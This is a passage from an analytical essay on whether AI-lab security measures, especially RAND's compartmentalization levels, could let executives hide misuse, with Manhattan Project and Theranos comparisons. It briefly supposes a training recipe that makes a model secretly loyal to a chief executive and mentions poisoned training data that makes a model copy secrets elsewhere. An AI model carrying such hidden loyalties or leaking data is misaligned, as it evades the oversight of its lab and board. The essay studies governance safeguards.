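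It does require at least two labs, and security is one of the main arguments for having only one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging them would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. The security benefit is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend but not necessarily fewer components, and Forethought notes that a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

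### The debate over keeping models internal

By November 2026 some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were considering an arrangement much like the one the critics fear. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, perhaps with outside access through products for business or science. Others wanted to stop training new models.

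These proposals carry very different risks of insider capture. Leaders get no stronger model to misuse if their lab stops training, but if it trains a model and doesn't release it, they get capabilities that nobody outside can match and a respectable reason for keeping the model internal. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted part of this point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow down releases.

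Outsiders knew something about these models from three sources. Anthropic chose to let one of its mathematicians use an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a company has little choice about disclosing a break-in. The third source, shown by Mills's report, was employees willing to talk, and a stricter security programme would try to silence them.

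### Two tests for a security measure

The arguments on both sides suggest asking whether any given measure binds the chief executive and whether the leadership can suspend it alone.

| Measure | Does it bind the chief executive? | Can the leadership suspend it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Barely, because someone who runs the model on the lab's own servers has no need to remove the weights | Yes, unless an outsider controls the equipment |
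| A shorter access list for the strongest model | Only if the list can exclude the chief executive | Yes, if the leaders write the list |
| Two-person approval for access to the weights | Yes, if the second person can safely refuse | Yes, if the leaders can replace that person or change the rule |
| Fingerprints of the weights stored with an outside body | Yes, for changes made after training | Not for fingerprints already handed over |
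| Precautions required by a government contract | Yes, as far as the contract reaches | No, because the government must agree |

A measure that fails both tests can still be worth having against spies. Forethought argues that safeguards a determined leader could remove would still reduce the risk, because many people seize power only when it is easy. Measures that take little of researchers' time are also harder to abolish, since a leader has no good excuse for dropping them.

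The second question also has an intermediate answer. Suppose a lab automatically sends its board a daily record of who used the strongest model and how much computing power they used. The chief executive may be able to stop the records, but the board will notice the next morning when they don't arrive.

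## Does compartmentalization leave only leaders with the whole picture?

Of the measures labs might take against spies, compartmentalization most directly affects how many employees understand what their company is doing. In a RAND study published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. They argue that a thief who breaks into one compartment gets only part of what the lab knows, and that fewer people have complete knowledge of its most sensitive techniques. Critics of secrecy fear the second effect, because people who know only a part may be unable to tell what the whole is for.

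### Why RAND relies on compartments

The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of which RAND had already identified in its work on weights. The other six are specific to insights, mainly because people can give an insight away by talking or by letting someone see it. A spy might steer an innocent-looking conversation towards a secret, question a former employee, hide a device in a meeting room, watch through a window or read a screen over someone's shoulder. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, friendly hackers who tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. The sixth new vector is corrupting training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

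Compartments limit how much any one person or device can leak. The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A lab can choose a different level for each asset, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

| Level | How the lab separates information | Examples of other rules for staff |
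|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It has no compartments | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Code-named compartments have access lists, and software monitors what passes between them | Screening of new hires, automated monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive insights require two people to open | Travel limits, disclosure of relationships, review of publications |
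| ISL5 | The top compartments have separate buildings, suppliers and staff | Clearances, no remote work, possibly living on site |

### Dr. Chen's request

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels work by following one request through a fictional lab. A team there has developed a training recipe that matches competitors' performance with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

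In a lab with no compartments and poor security, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of those accounts gets an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. The lab could not work out afterwards how many copies exist. At ISL1, the lab encrypts and logs its communications, but Chen and every other employee can still open the other team's files.

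At ISL2, Chen has to ask her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head of the training team sends back a summary. Only good judgement enforces this process. At ISL3, the training team's compartment has a meaningless code name, ALPINE, and Chen's is called SUMMIT. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

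At ISL4, two authorised people in ALPINE have to approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique mark, so the lab could trace a leak back to her. Her computer also restricts the export of anything she writes using the summary. An attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server could not read ALPINE's files, which are encrypted with different keys.

At ISL5 Chen doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it is carried on a storage device to a handover point under a two-person rule. A foreign state would now need a separate operation against each compartment.

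The example convincingly shows how compartments frustrate thieves, but it does not consider that something might be wrong with the recipe itself. One step might train the model to be secretly loyal to the chief executive. At ISL1, Chen or any other curious colleague with the right expertise could come across that step. At ISL2 and above, Chen gets only a summary, written by the team whose work she would need to check.

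Looking further would also become risky. At ISL3, repeated copying from several compartments to one place triggers an alert. Both a spy and an employee gathering evidence of misconduct would behave this way. At ISL4, the lab plants slightly altered versions of its secrets so it can identify whoever leaks them. The whistleblower channel from ISL2 remains open at both levels, but an employee who has seen one piece of a scheme can report only that piece.

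### Does the study consider oversight?

The study names lost productivity as the main drawback of the higher levels, along with damage to collaboration and company culture. Participants generally did not dispute these drawbacks or the need for strict measures, but they disagreed about whether protecting particular insights justified the drawbacks. The study does not discuss another drawback, which is that fewer employees could notice if their leaders misused the technology.

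The RAND study does not discuss the abuse of power by executives, partly because of who took part and what the researchers asked them. RAND held a two-day workshop in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten contributing separately in writing, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The study lists four participants with expertise in security leadership, four in security engineering, three in hardware security, three in attacks that target people, one in AI research and one in AI safety. The workshop discussed what an insight is, who could steal one and which measures reduce the risk. These experts were well qualified to judge whether a compartment would stop a spy, but the study's omission of abuse by executives is not evidence that compartments have no effect on it.

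The researchers also considered only threats to confidentiality, meaning theft and leaks. They take no position on which insights a lab should protect, and leave each organisation to decide how much protection is justified. The omission therefore fits the study's scope, but a lab that relied on the study alone would have no plan for supervising its leaders.

Some of the measures could still help expose misuse by leaders. At ISL4, people in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties, so that whoever fills in for them may discover misuse. The lab writes its most important logs to media that nobody can overwrite, which would make it harder even for an executive to hide what happened. Independent assessors test every compartment for leaks, but they are not asked to judge the work done inside it. The study's recommendations use the word "oversight" only in connection with employees who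 live on site, where it means watching those employees.

### How quickly witnesses disappear

A small reduction in access can greatly reduce the number of people able to recognise a scheme. RAND does not calculate this effect, and the model and numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose someone can recognise a scheme only after seeing *m* separate pieces of it. Each of the lab's *N* employees has a probability *f* of seeing any given piece, independently of the other pieces and of what colleagues see. The chance that one employee sees all the pieces is *f*<sup>*m*</sup>, so on average *N* × *f*<sup>*m*</sup> employees can recognise the scheme. If a secret training method also comes in *m* pieces, a spy on the staff has the same *f*<sup>*m*</sup> chance of seeing all of it.

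The table assumes 1,000 employees and three pieces. The last column also assumes that each employee who recognises the scheme has a one in ten chance of reporting it.

| Share of the pieces each employee sees | Average number who can recognise the scheme | One spy's chance of seeing the whole method | Chance that somebody reports the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 12.5% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 8 | 0.8% | 55% |
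| 10% | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

When the share falls from a half to a tenth, the spy becomes 125 times less likely to succeed, but the number of potential witnesses also falls from 125 to an average of one, leaving a 37 per cent chance that no employee can recognise the scheme. None of this affects leaders who see everything. The middle row is more encouraging, because the spy's chance of success is already below 1 per cent and the scheme is still more likely than not to come to light.

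The model is crude. It assumes that access is independent, which is not really true, so it could underestimate or overestimate how many people can recognise the scheme. If 100 employees saw everything and the other 900 saw nothing, the average share would still be a tenth, but 100 people could recognise the scheme. If instead every employee works in exactly one compartment, and each of the three pieces is in a different compartment, nobody below the leadership can recognise the scheme alone, however many people the lab employs.

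Three colleagues with one piece of information each could also work out the truth by talking over lunch. From ISL3 upwards, however, that conversation would break the agreements they had signed not to share information across compartments.

Sometimes one piece of a scheme is enough to reveal it. If the chief executive tells an engineer to delete the records of who used a model, the engineer has reason to be suspicious without seeing the rest of the plan. If a tenth of the 1,000 employees see such a piece, 100 people could recognise the scheme. Compartments are therefore best at hiding schemes that leaders can divide into harmless-looking tasks.

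Finally, a spy looks for the missing pieces, while most employees are busy with their jobs and aren't looking for misconduct. So a real spy would probably do better than the table suggests, and real witnesses would probably do worse.

### The walls labs have built

No lab is known to work as the study describes for ISL5. OpenAI's shared code repository is closer to the lab where Dr. Chen could open every file. AsiaOne's sources said OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI and one of the sources said the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

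In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the repository's size and the demands on it had increased "at a staggering pace" over the past year. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a shared repository makes it easier to work across projects but does not isolate them as separate repositories would. In the model above, the share *f* is high for whatever OpenAI keeps there. That is bad for security, but it helps employees find out what other teams are doing.

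OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the Financial Times called "tented spaces", according to Constantin's summary of the newspaper's report. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a Menlo Park building closed to the company's other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has also hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff.

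A research group can be closed to outsiders and still let many of its members see enough of the work to notice a problem. Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was closed to the outside world but let its scientists discuss much of the work with one another. If Meta's researchers share their work freely inside their building, many of them could notice something wrong, although nobody elsewhere in the company could. Compartments inside the building would remove that check. Outsiders can see the building's turnstiles but not the more important access lists, which determine who may open which files.

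### Could the rules bind executives?

At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments may belong to only one compartment or a closely related set. Moving to another requires a formal review and, where appropriate, a waiting period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these limits particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but they do not mention executives.

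Read literally, the rule could apply to a chief executive. According to the study, no single insider should be able to obtain a complete set of insights at ISL4, and the strict constraints of ISL5 allow no exceptions, even in an emergency. Leaders also have little need for the secrets. A chief executive can use the kind of summary Dr. Chen receives to decide whether to train a larger model, without learning the recipe.

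Such a rule would make it harder for an executive to tamper with a model's training. It would also protect the lab from spies, because executives travel, meet foreign officials and are attractive targets. Meta's rule for senior vice-presidents suggests that a company can exclude senior executives, but it is weak evidence that a company can exclude the person at the top.

But the rule covers knowledge of techniques, and a leader's power depends more on deciding what the lab does with them. Someone has to create the compartments, appoint their heads, divide the computing power among them and set their tasks. A chief executive who has never seen ALPINE's code could still split a project among three compartments, each of which would have refused the whole project.

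Somebody must also know what all the compartments are for. ISL3 requires the lab to keep a document that describes each compartment's purpose and contents, and to treat the list of what the code names stand for as secret. Whoever holds these documents has an outline of everything the lab is doing. The study does not specify who should hold them. If the holders are the chief executive and a security chief who reports to the chief executive, the outline stays with the people whom others most need to check.

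Strict compartments could also leave the leaders poorly informed. If leaders too received only summaries, they would depend on the people who wrote them, and the head of a compartment could hide a dangerous result from the chief executive as easily as from Dr. Chen. Compartments prevent nearly everyone except the leaders from having the whole picture. Leaders may not have it either, but they usually keep the authority to ask for more.

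A lab could give someone else the same authority, such as a reviewer who may enter every compartment and reports to the board. That reviewer would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, and ISL5's rule against working across top compartments would prohibit the position. A lab that wanted both ISL5 and internal oversight would need to write an exception for the reviewer and make sure the chief executive could not use it too.

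### Assistants that can read everything

An AI assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more of a company's files. But if it can read every compartment, employees may learn from its answers what the access rules were meant to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this risk among their 44 attack vectors. A coding assistant with wider permissions than any of its users might suggest a few lines that reproduce another team's secret method, without anyone intending a leak.

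Prosecutors allege that the engineer in the recorder case had similar help. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to identify which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The filing does not show that the tool bypassed any access restrictions. The tool may only have saved him a lot of searching, and it could also help an honest employee trying to understand what the company was doing.

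Intelligence agencies, which have relied on compartments for much longer than AI labs, face the same difficulty. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that an AI assistant given too little information can't do its job, but "feed it enough, it knows too much." The solution depends on how the assistant gets its information. If it looks up documents when someone asks a question, the lab can limit its search to those the person may read. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns of security incidents if the search system doesn't enforce these limits. If the lab has trained the assistant on the secret documents, the information is in the model's weights, and checking the user's permissions may not keep it out of the answers.

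Under ISL2 in the RAND study, a lab may train a model on sensitive insights only after a review, and may use the model only within the same security boundary. ISL4 bans coding assistants that send data to an outside company. The ban doesn't cover an assistant the lab runs itself, which could still carry information between compartments if its permissions were too wide. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance among the field's priorities, so setting these permissions does not yet have a standard solution.

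AI agents are also taking over work in which human engineers might have noticed a scheme. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude can now carry out cycles of research by itself. It also reports that the company's staff and AI systems merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. That is too many for any workforce to read with much care.

A lab can also put agents into compartments. OpenAI says that it gives the long-running agents it uses internally their own identities, confines them to restricted environments and records what they do. With its own identity, an agent can have its own access list, and a reviewer could use the records to see what it did. Who may read those records matters a great deal, as it does for the document that describes the compartments.

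Limiting each answer to what the user is allowed to see would restore the compartments for Dr. Chen, but it could increase the advantage of anyone allowed to see everything. In the past, a chief executive who wanted the whole picture had to ask the head of each compartment, so each head learned what the chief executive was interested in. An assistant with access to all the compartments could assemble the same picture in minutes without the heads knowing. Giving each compartment a separate assistant would prevent this, unless the chief executive could order an engineer to connect them.

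## Did Manhattan Project secrecy determine who decided on the bomb's use?

General Leslie Groves, who from September 1942 headed the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was roughly in the position of a leader who can see into every compartment while almost everyone else sees only one. Kokotajlo said that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. The comparison with frontier AI labs supports the critics of secrecy only if the project's security, besides hiding the bomb from enemies, also affected who decided to use it, and perhaps whether anyone used it at all.

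### Groves's compartments

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a civilian research committee in Washington adopted strict compartmentalization in 1940, two years before the Army took over. Groves later extended it to a huge industrial programme. He wanted people to understand their own part of the work "and nothing more", he wrote in a memoir quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025). According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

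The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was a partial exception. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought his staff could not solve the hardest problems without them. In a memo reproduced in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he sought a middle ground between the free exchange most scientists wanted and the strict separation Groves wanted. The exception covered only the senior scientists at a site with about 6,100 employees. The plants in Tennessee and Washington State employed about 85,000 people, including construction workers.

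Groves could overrule the security system himself. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "irrespective of the information which you have", because he considered him essential. The head of the project's counterintelligence group reported directly to Groves, and when the Army tried to hand counterintelligence work to its regional commands, Groves moved the group into his own organisation and made its head his special assistant.

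### Who knew

By early 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, many of whom did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Congress funded it but knew little more than they did. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) lists the four senators and three House leaders whom President Franklin Roosevelt had agreed to inform of the project's general purposes.

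Other members of Congress were growing impatient, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told Stimson in February 1945 (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The War Department had taken the project's money from general Army funds. When a House subcommittee asked about it in closed session, officials said they had spent $1.2 billion and that the work was most important to winning the war, but declined to answer several other questions. One congressman, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed showing him what the department had spent on land, housing and roads. He also suggested that congressional leaders pick four members "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the two main plants.

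The department had already refused to let a Senate committee on war spending visit the plutonium plant in Washington State. The committee's chairman, Harry Truman, became vice-president in January 1945 and president when Roosevelt died on April 12.

Few people in the executive branch knew much either. Roosevelt's policy group consisted of Vice-President Henry Wallace, Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, learned of the project only after he took office in late 1944. Even Roosevelt did not keep the reports he received. Groves explained that they went back to him so that there would be "but a single repository". Roosevelt's successor therefore depended heavily on Groves and Stimson to tell him what had been decided.

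### How the decision was made

Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing on the bomb on April 25, 1945. It lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to the document collection that accompanies Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility*. In a three-page memo, Stimson warned that atomic weapons might destroy modern civilization. Groves's much longer memo covered the science, factories, funding and plan of operations. In it, he predicted that the first bomb would be ready about August 1 and wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan."

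The Americans started the project because they believed they were racing Germany, and the target shifted to Japan only by mid-1944, according to History News Network (2005). That September, Roosevelt and British prime minister Winston Churchill privately agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", with a warning that more would follow. The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition Risk Reduction During the Cold War* notes that nobody knows what Truman would have made of this cautious wording if he had seen it. His not seeing it is one of the likelier ways secrecy affected the decision, because he began with Groves's version of the plan and had few other people to ask.

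In May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of eight that included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Oppenheimer and three other physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advised it as a scientific panel. On May 31 the members agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers and their houses close by. The next day they agreed that the military should choose the target and should use the bomb "as soon as possible", according to notes quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Oppenheimer', the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023). They also favoured attacking without warning. The historian David Kennedy, quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *60 Years After the Decision to Use the Atom Bomb*, writes that scholars have searched the committee's records "in vain" for the deliberation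 such a decision seemed to require.

Groves drafted the order to attack. Marshall and Stimson, who were with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany, approved it, and General Thomas Handy signed it in Washington on July 25. It listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as possible targets for the first bomb. Under the order, the air force was to drop further bombs as soon as the project had them ready, so nobody had to make a separate decision to bomb Nagasaki.

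Historians disagree about Truman's part in the decision to use the bomb. The editor's notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, set out the main positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice among several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans".

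Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw the order of July 25, although most historians assume he did. That day Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this because he had misunderstood a conversation in which he and Stimson agreed to spare Kyoto. A telegram that Stimson had shown him could also have misled him about the timetable. It gave August 6 and August 24 as the dates for the first two bombs of the type already tested, but omitted that a bomb of another type would be ready at nearly the same time as the first.

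Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently, and a missing document is weak evidence of what a president knew. But if Wellerstein is right, the officials running the operation understood it better than the president responsible for it.

### Three objections from Chicago

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected in three ways during June and July. On June 2 Compton, the laboratory's director, told his staff about the Interim Committee's findings. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, describes a "flurry of activity" as a result. On June 11 a committee under the physicist James Franck finished a report.

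*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It also argued that secrecy could protect America's lead for only a few years, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics.

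The Franck report got further than the other two objections. Compton sent it to Stimson on June 12 and urged him to study it, despite his own doubts about its recommendations. The scientific panel, which included Compton, then reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on June 21, and five days later Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised the report's arguments for him. Stimson therefore had the scientists' main argument a month before the attack order. A military censor later inked out one sentence of the report and softened another, which had said that the decision should not be left to military tacticians alone. These changes may have come too late to affect the decision.

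The second objection was a poll, which Compton suggested. The chemist Farrington Daniels reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). Section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, and Daniels had every copy returned and destroyed.

| What should the United States do? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
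| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Five in six voters wanted some kind of demonstration before or instead of full use. Yet 87 per cent chose an option that allowed full military use, at least as a last resort. The most popular option was ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping a bomb on a naval base. Compton sent the results up the chain of command, where an official who favoured the existing plan could have read them as support for it.

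The third objection was a petition by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the project. Szilard had tried to reach Truman in the spring, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum. In early July he sent a draft of the petition to colleagues at other sites. In his cover letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' immoral acts.

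The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) was dated July 17 and had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes what happened to Szilard's petition. At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, military authorities stopped people from circulating it because it implied that the United States had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Groves insisted that Szilard use official channels, so the petition went from Compton to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves,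 who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

On July 4, Groves also wrote to Churchill's science adviser, looking for evidence he could use against Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Officials later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers from the documents that the lists were meant for retaliation, and the museum reports that few signers were able to continue in weapons work, some because they could not get clearances and others because they had moral objections.

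Groves could justify most of these obstacles on security grounds. The petition did reveal the bomb's existence to anyone at Oak Ridge who did not already know about it. But the official channel he required ran through his own office, so he could defeat the petition by holding it until it was too late to affect the decision.

### Would wider knowledge have changed the decision?

Secrecy clearly helped determine who took part in the decision. It is much less clear that a larger group would have decided differently, because most officials who knew about the bomb wanted to use it. *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Bernstein, 1995) argues that using the bomb did not raise profound moral questions for policymakers before Hiroshima. By then, American and British bombers had already burned many cities.

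Several military leaders criticised the bombing after the war, but this may not mean that Truman would have met strong opposition if he had consulted them beforehand. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, warns against treating their postwar statements as evidence of their earlier views. He finds no good evidence that, before Hiroshima, any of six top commanders, including Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral William Leahy, opposed using the bomb on Japan. Eisenhower's case is disputed, as the title of the History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings about First Nuclear Use* indicates.

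Some officials with full access had doubts. Marshall warned in May of the "opprobrium" that might follow from using such force badly. Ralph Bard, the Navy's under secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, recommended on June 27 that the United States warn Japan first. Their doubts did not change the plan, which suggests that knowledge alone was not enough to change it. The doubters might have had more influence if they had known about each other, but this can't be tested.

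Truman might have gone ahead even if he had read Szilard's petition. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough and did not mention an atomic bomb, but Truman could reasonably have thought he had met the petition's main condition.

A better-informed Congress could even have pushed towards using the bomb. Members had complained to Patterson about waste and expense, and it would have been awkward to tell them that the government had spent $1.2 billion on a weapon it didn't intend to use. Franck and colleagues anticipated this argument and answered that the public would understand if the government kept such a weapon for extreme emergencies.

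The pattern of dissent among the scientists is also mixed. Chicago's staff produced their report soon after Compton told them more, so information did encourage objections. But Szilard's petition got nowhere at Los Alamos, where discussion of the weapon itself was freest and many people knew enough to sign. A trusted director's advice discouraged its circulation there.

Wider consultation could more plausibly have changed how the United States used the bomb, including whether it gave a warning and how long it waited before dropping another. Events after Nagasaki offer some evidence. On August 10 Groves told Marshall in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. According to Wallace's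 diary, Truman said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he disliked killing "all those kids".

Wellerstein takes this as a sign that Truman acted once he understood what the bombs did to civilians. But Japan had offered to surrender that same day, which gave Truman another reason to stop. Both explanations may be true, and neither shows what he would have done on August 7 if someone had asked him to approve a second attack.

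Bernstein and Sherwin argue that senior officials could have avoided the bombing of Nagasaki, which immediately killed at least 39,000 people, by keeping control themselves instead of delegating it to Groves. Another historian, Robert Maddox, answers that a second bomb was necessary because Japanese hardliners could have explained away the first. Burr presents both views without choosing between them. The secrecy probably did not determine whether the United States used an atomic bomb, but delegation under that secrecy may have affected whether it used a second.

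### The spies inside the fence

The project's leaders wanted secrecy mainly to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb. Secrecy largely achieved this. Japan's foreign minister heard about the atomic attack from a news agency, and the Japanese army wanted to find out what had happened to Hiroshima before the government decided anything.

Investigators still conducted more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks they found came from carelessness or ignorance. Groves also knew about Soviet spying. He wrote in his April memo to Stimson that the Soviets had been trying to learn about the project since early 1943, and that Army intelligence and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had "carefully watched" their efforts.

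The Manhattan Project's security officers missed at least three spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British scientists who joined the project. Theodore Hall was an American physicist still in his teens when he arrived, and David Greenglass was an Army machinist. All three gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

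Fuchs worked on the physics of the plutonium bomb and Greenglass helped to make its parts, so each could have betrayed something valuable without leaving his own compartment. Groves's defenders could still say that the spies succeeded at the site where Oppenheimer had relaxed the rules, and scientific discussions there probably gave Fuchs and Hall a wider view. But stricter separation might also have delayed the weapon it was meant to protect.

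The time that spies saved the Soviet Union is hard to estimate. In June 1945 Franck and his Chicago colleagues guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its bomb four years later. Either the stolen information saved little time or Franck's group had overestimated how quickly others could work without it.

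Kokotajlo's comparison is broadly fair, since the Soviet government received details of the bomb's design while most of Congress did not officially know what the money was for. The rules also hindered Szilard much more than Fuchs, because Szilard followed them. He submitted his petition through the required channel, where Groves could delay it, while Fuchs ignored the rules and met a courier.

### A wartime project and a company

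The comparison with an AI lab has limits. Truman was the lawful commander of the armed forces, and a company's chief executive has no such authority, except perhaps in a government-run project of the kind some people have proposed for AI. Governments at war also often leave decisions about weapons and targets to a few officials, so Groves's compartmentalization was at most part of the reason so few people decided on the bomb's use. The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and its leaders broadly agreed on the aim of ending the war quickly, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a secret project's leaders want something their superiors would forbid.

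In other respects, a lab could be harder to restrain than the Manhattan Project was. Groves needed bomber crews, a base in the Pacific and approval from Marshall and Stimson. The American government announced the bomb on the day it destroyed Hiroshima, and Truman could stop further atomic attacks four days later. With a capable enough model, a lab's leaders might not need such help or approval, and the board might never learn that it had reason to step in.

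The board would also need to hear about the model early. By the time Truman received his briefing, commanders had chosen Tinian as the bombers' base and trained a special air group, and Groves had an approximate date for the first bomb. The order to attack came thirteen weeks later. In that time, Truman's clearest contribution to the choice of targets was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto. If directors first learn of a model when executives already have staff, computing power and a timetable for using it, they can still object, but they will have to stop a plan that is already under way.

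## How has corporate secrecy hidden executive wrongdoing?

Groves and his superiors broadly agreed on what their secret was for, but company executives can use secrecy to hide wrongdoing from the directors, investors and regulators who are supposed to supervise them. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, is one of the best-documented examples because two criminal trials, each lasting nearly four months, made its inner workings public.

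### What Theranos hid

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised fast, cheap and accurate tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, became its president and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' samples. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld their convictions, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples but ran only twelve of them on the Edison, the only device of its own that it used to test patients' blood. It ran other tests on machines from established manufacturers, some of which it had modified. The Edison repeatedly failed quality checks. Employees told Holmes and Balwani at the time, but the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something else.

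Fortune (2018) reported that Theranos kept its departments apart and prevented employees from discussing projects with one another. Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* gives a similar account from Tyler Shultz, a former employee. Theranos's confidentiality rules for staff, later an exhibit at trial, required everyone to sign an agreement, and to sign further agreements for particularly sensitive tasks. Staff also had to report any suspected misconduct to management so that the company could pursue people who had misused its secrets, but reporting to management is of little use to an employee who suspects management itself.

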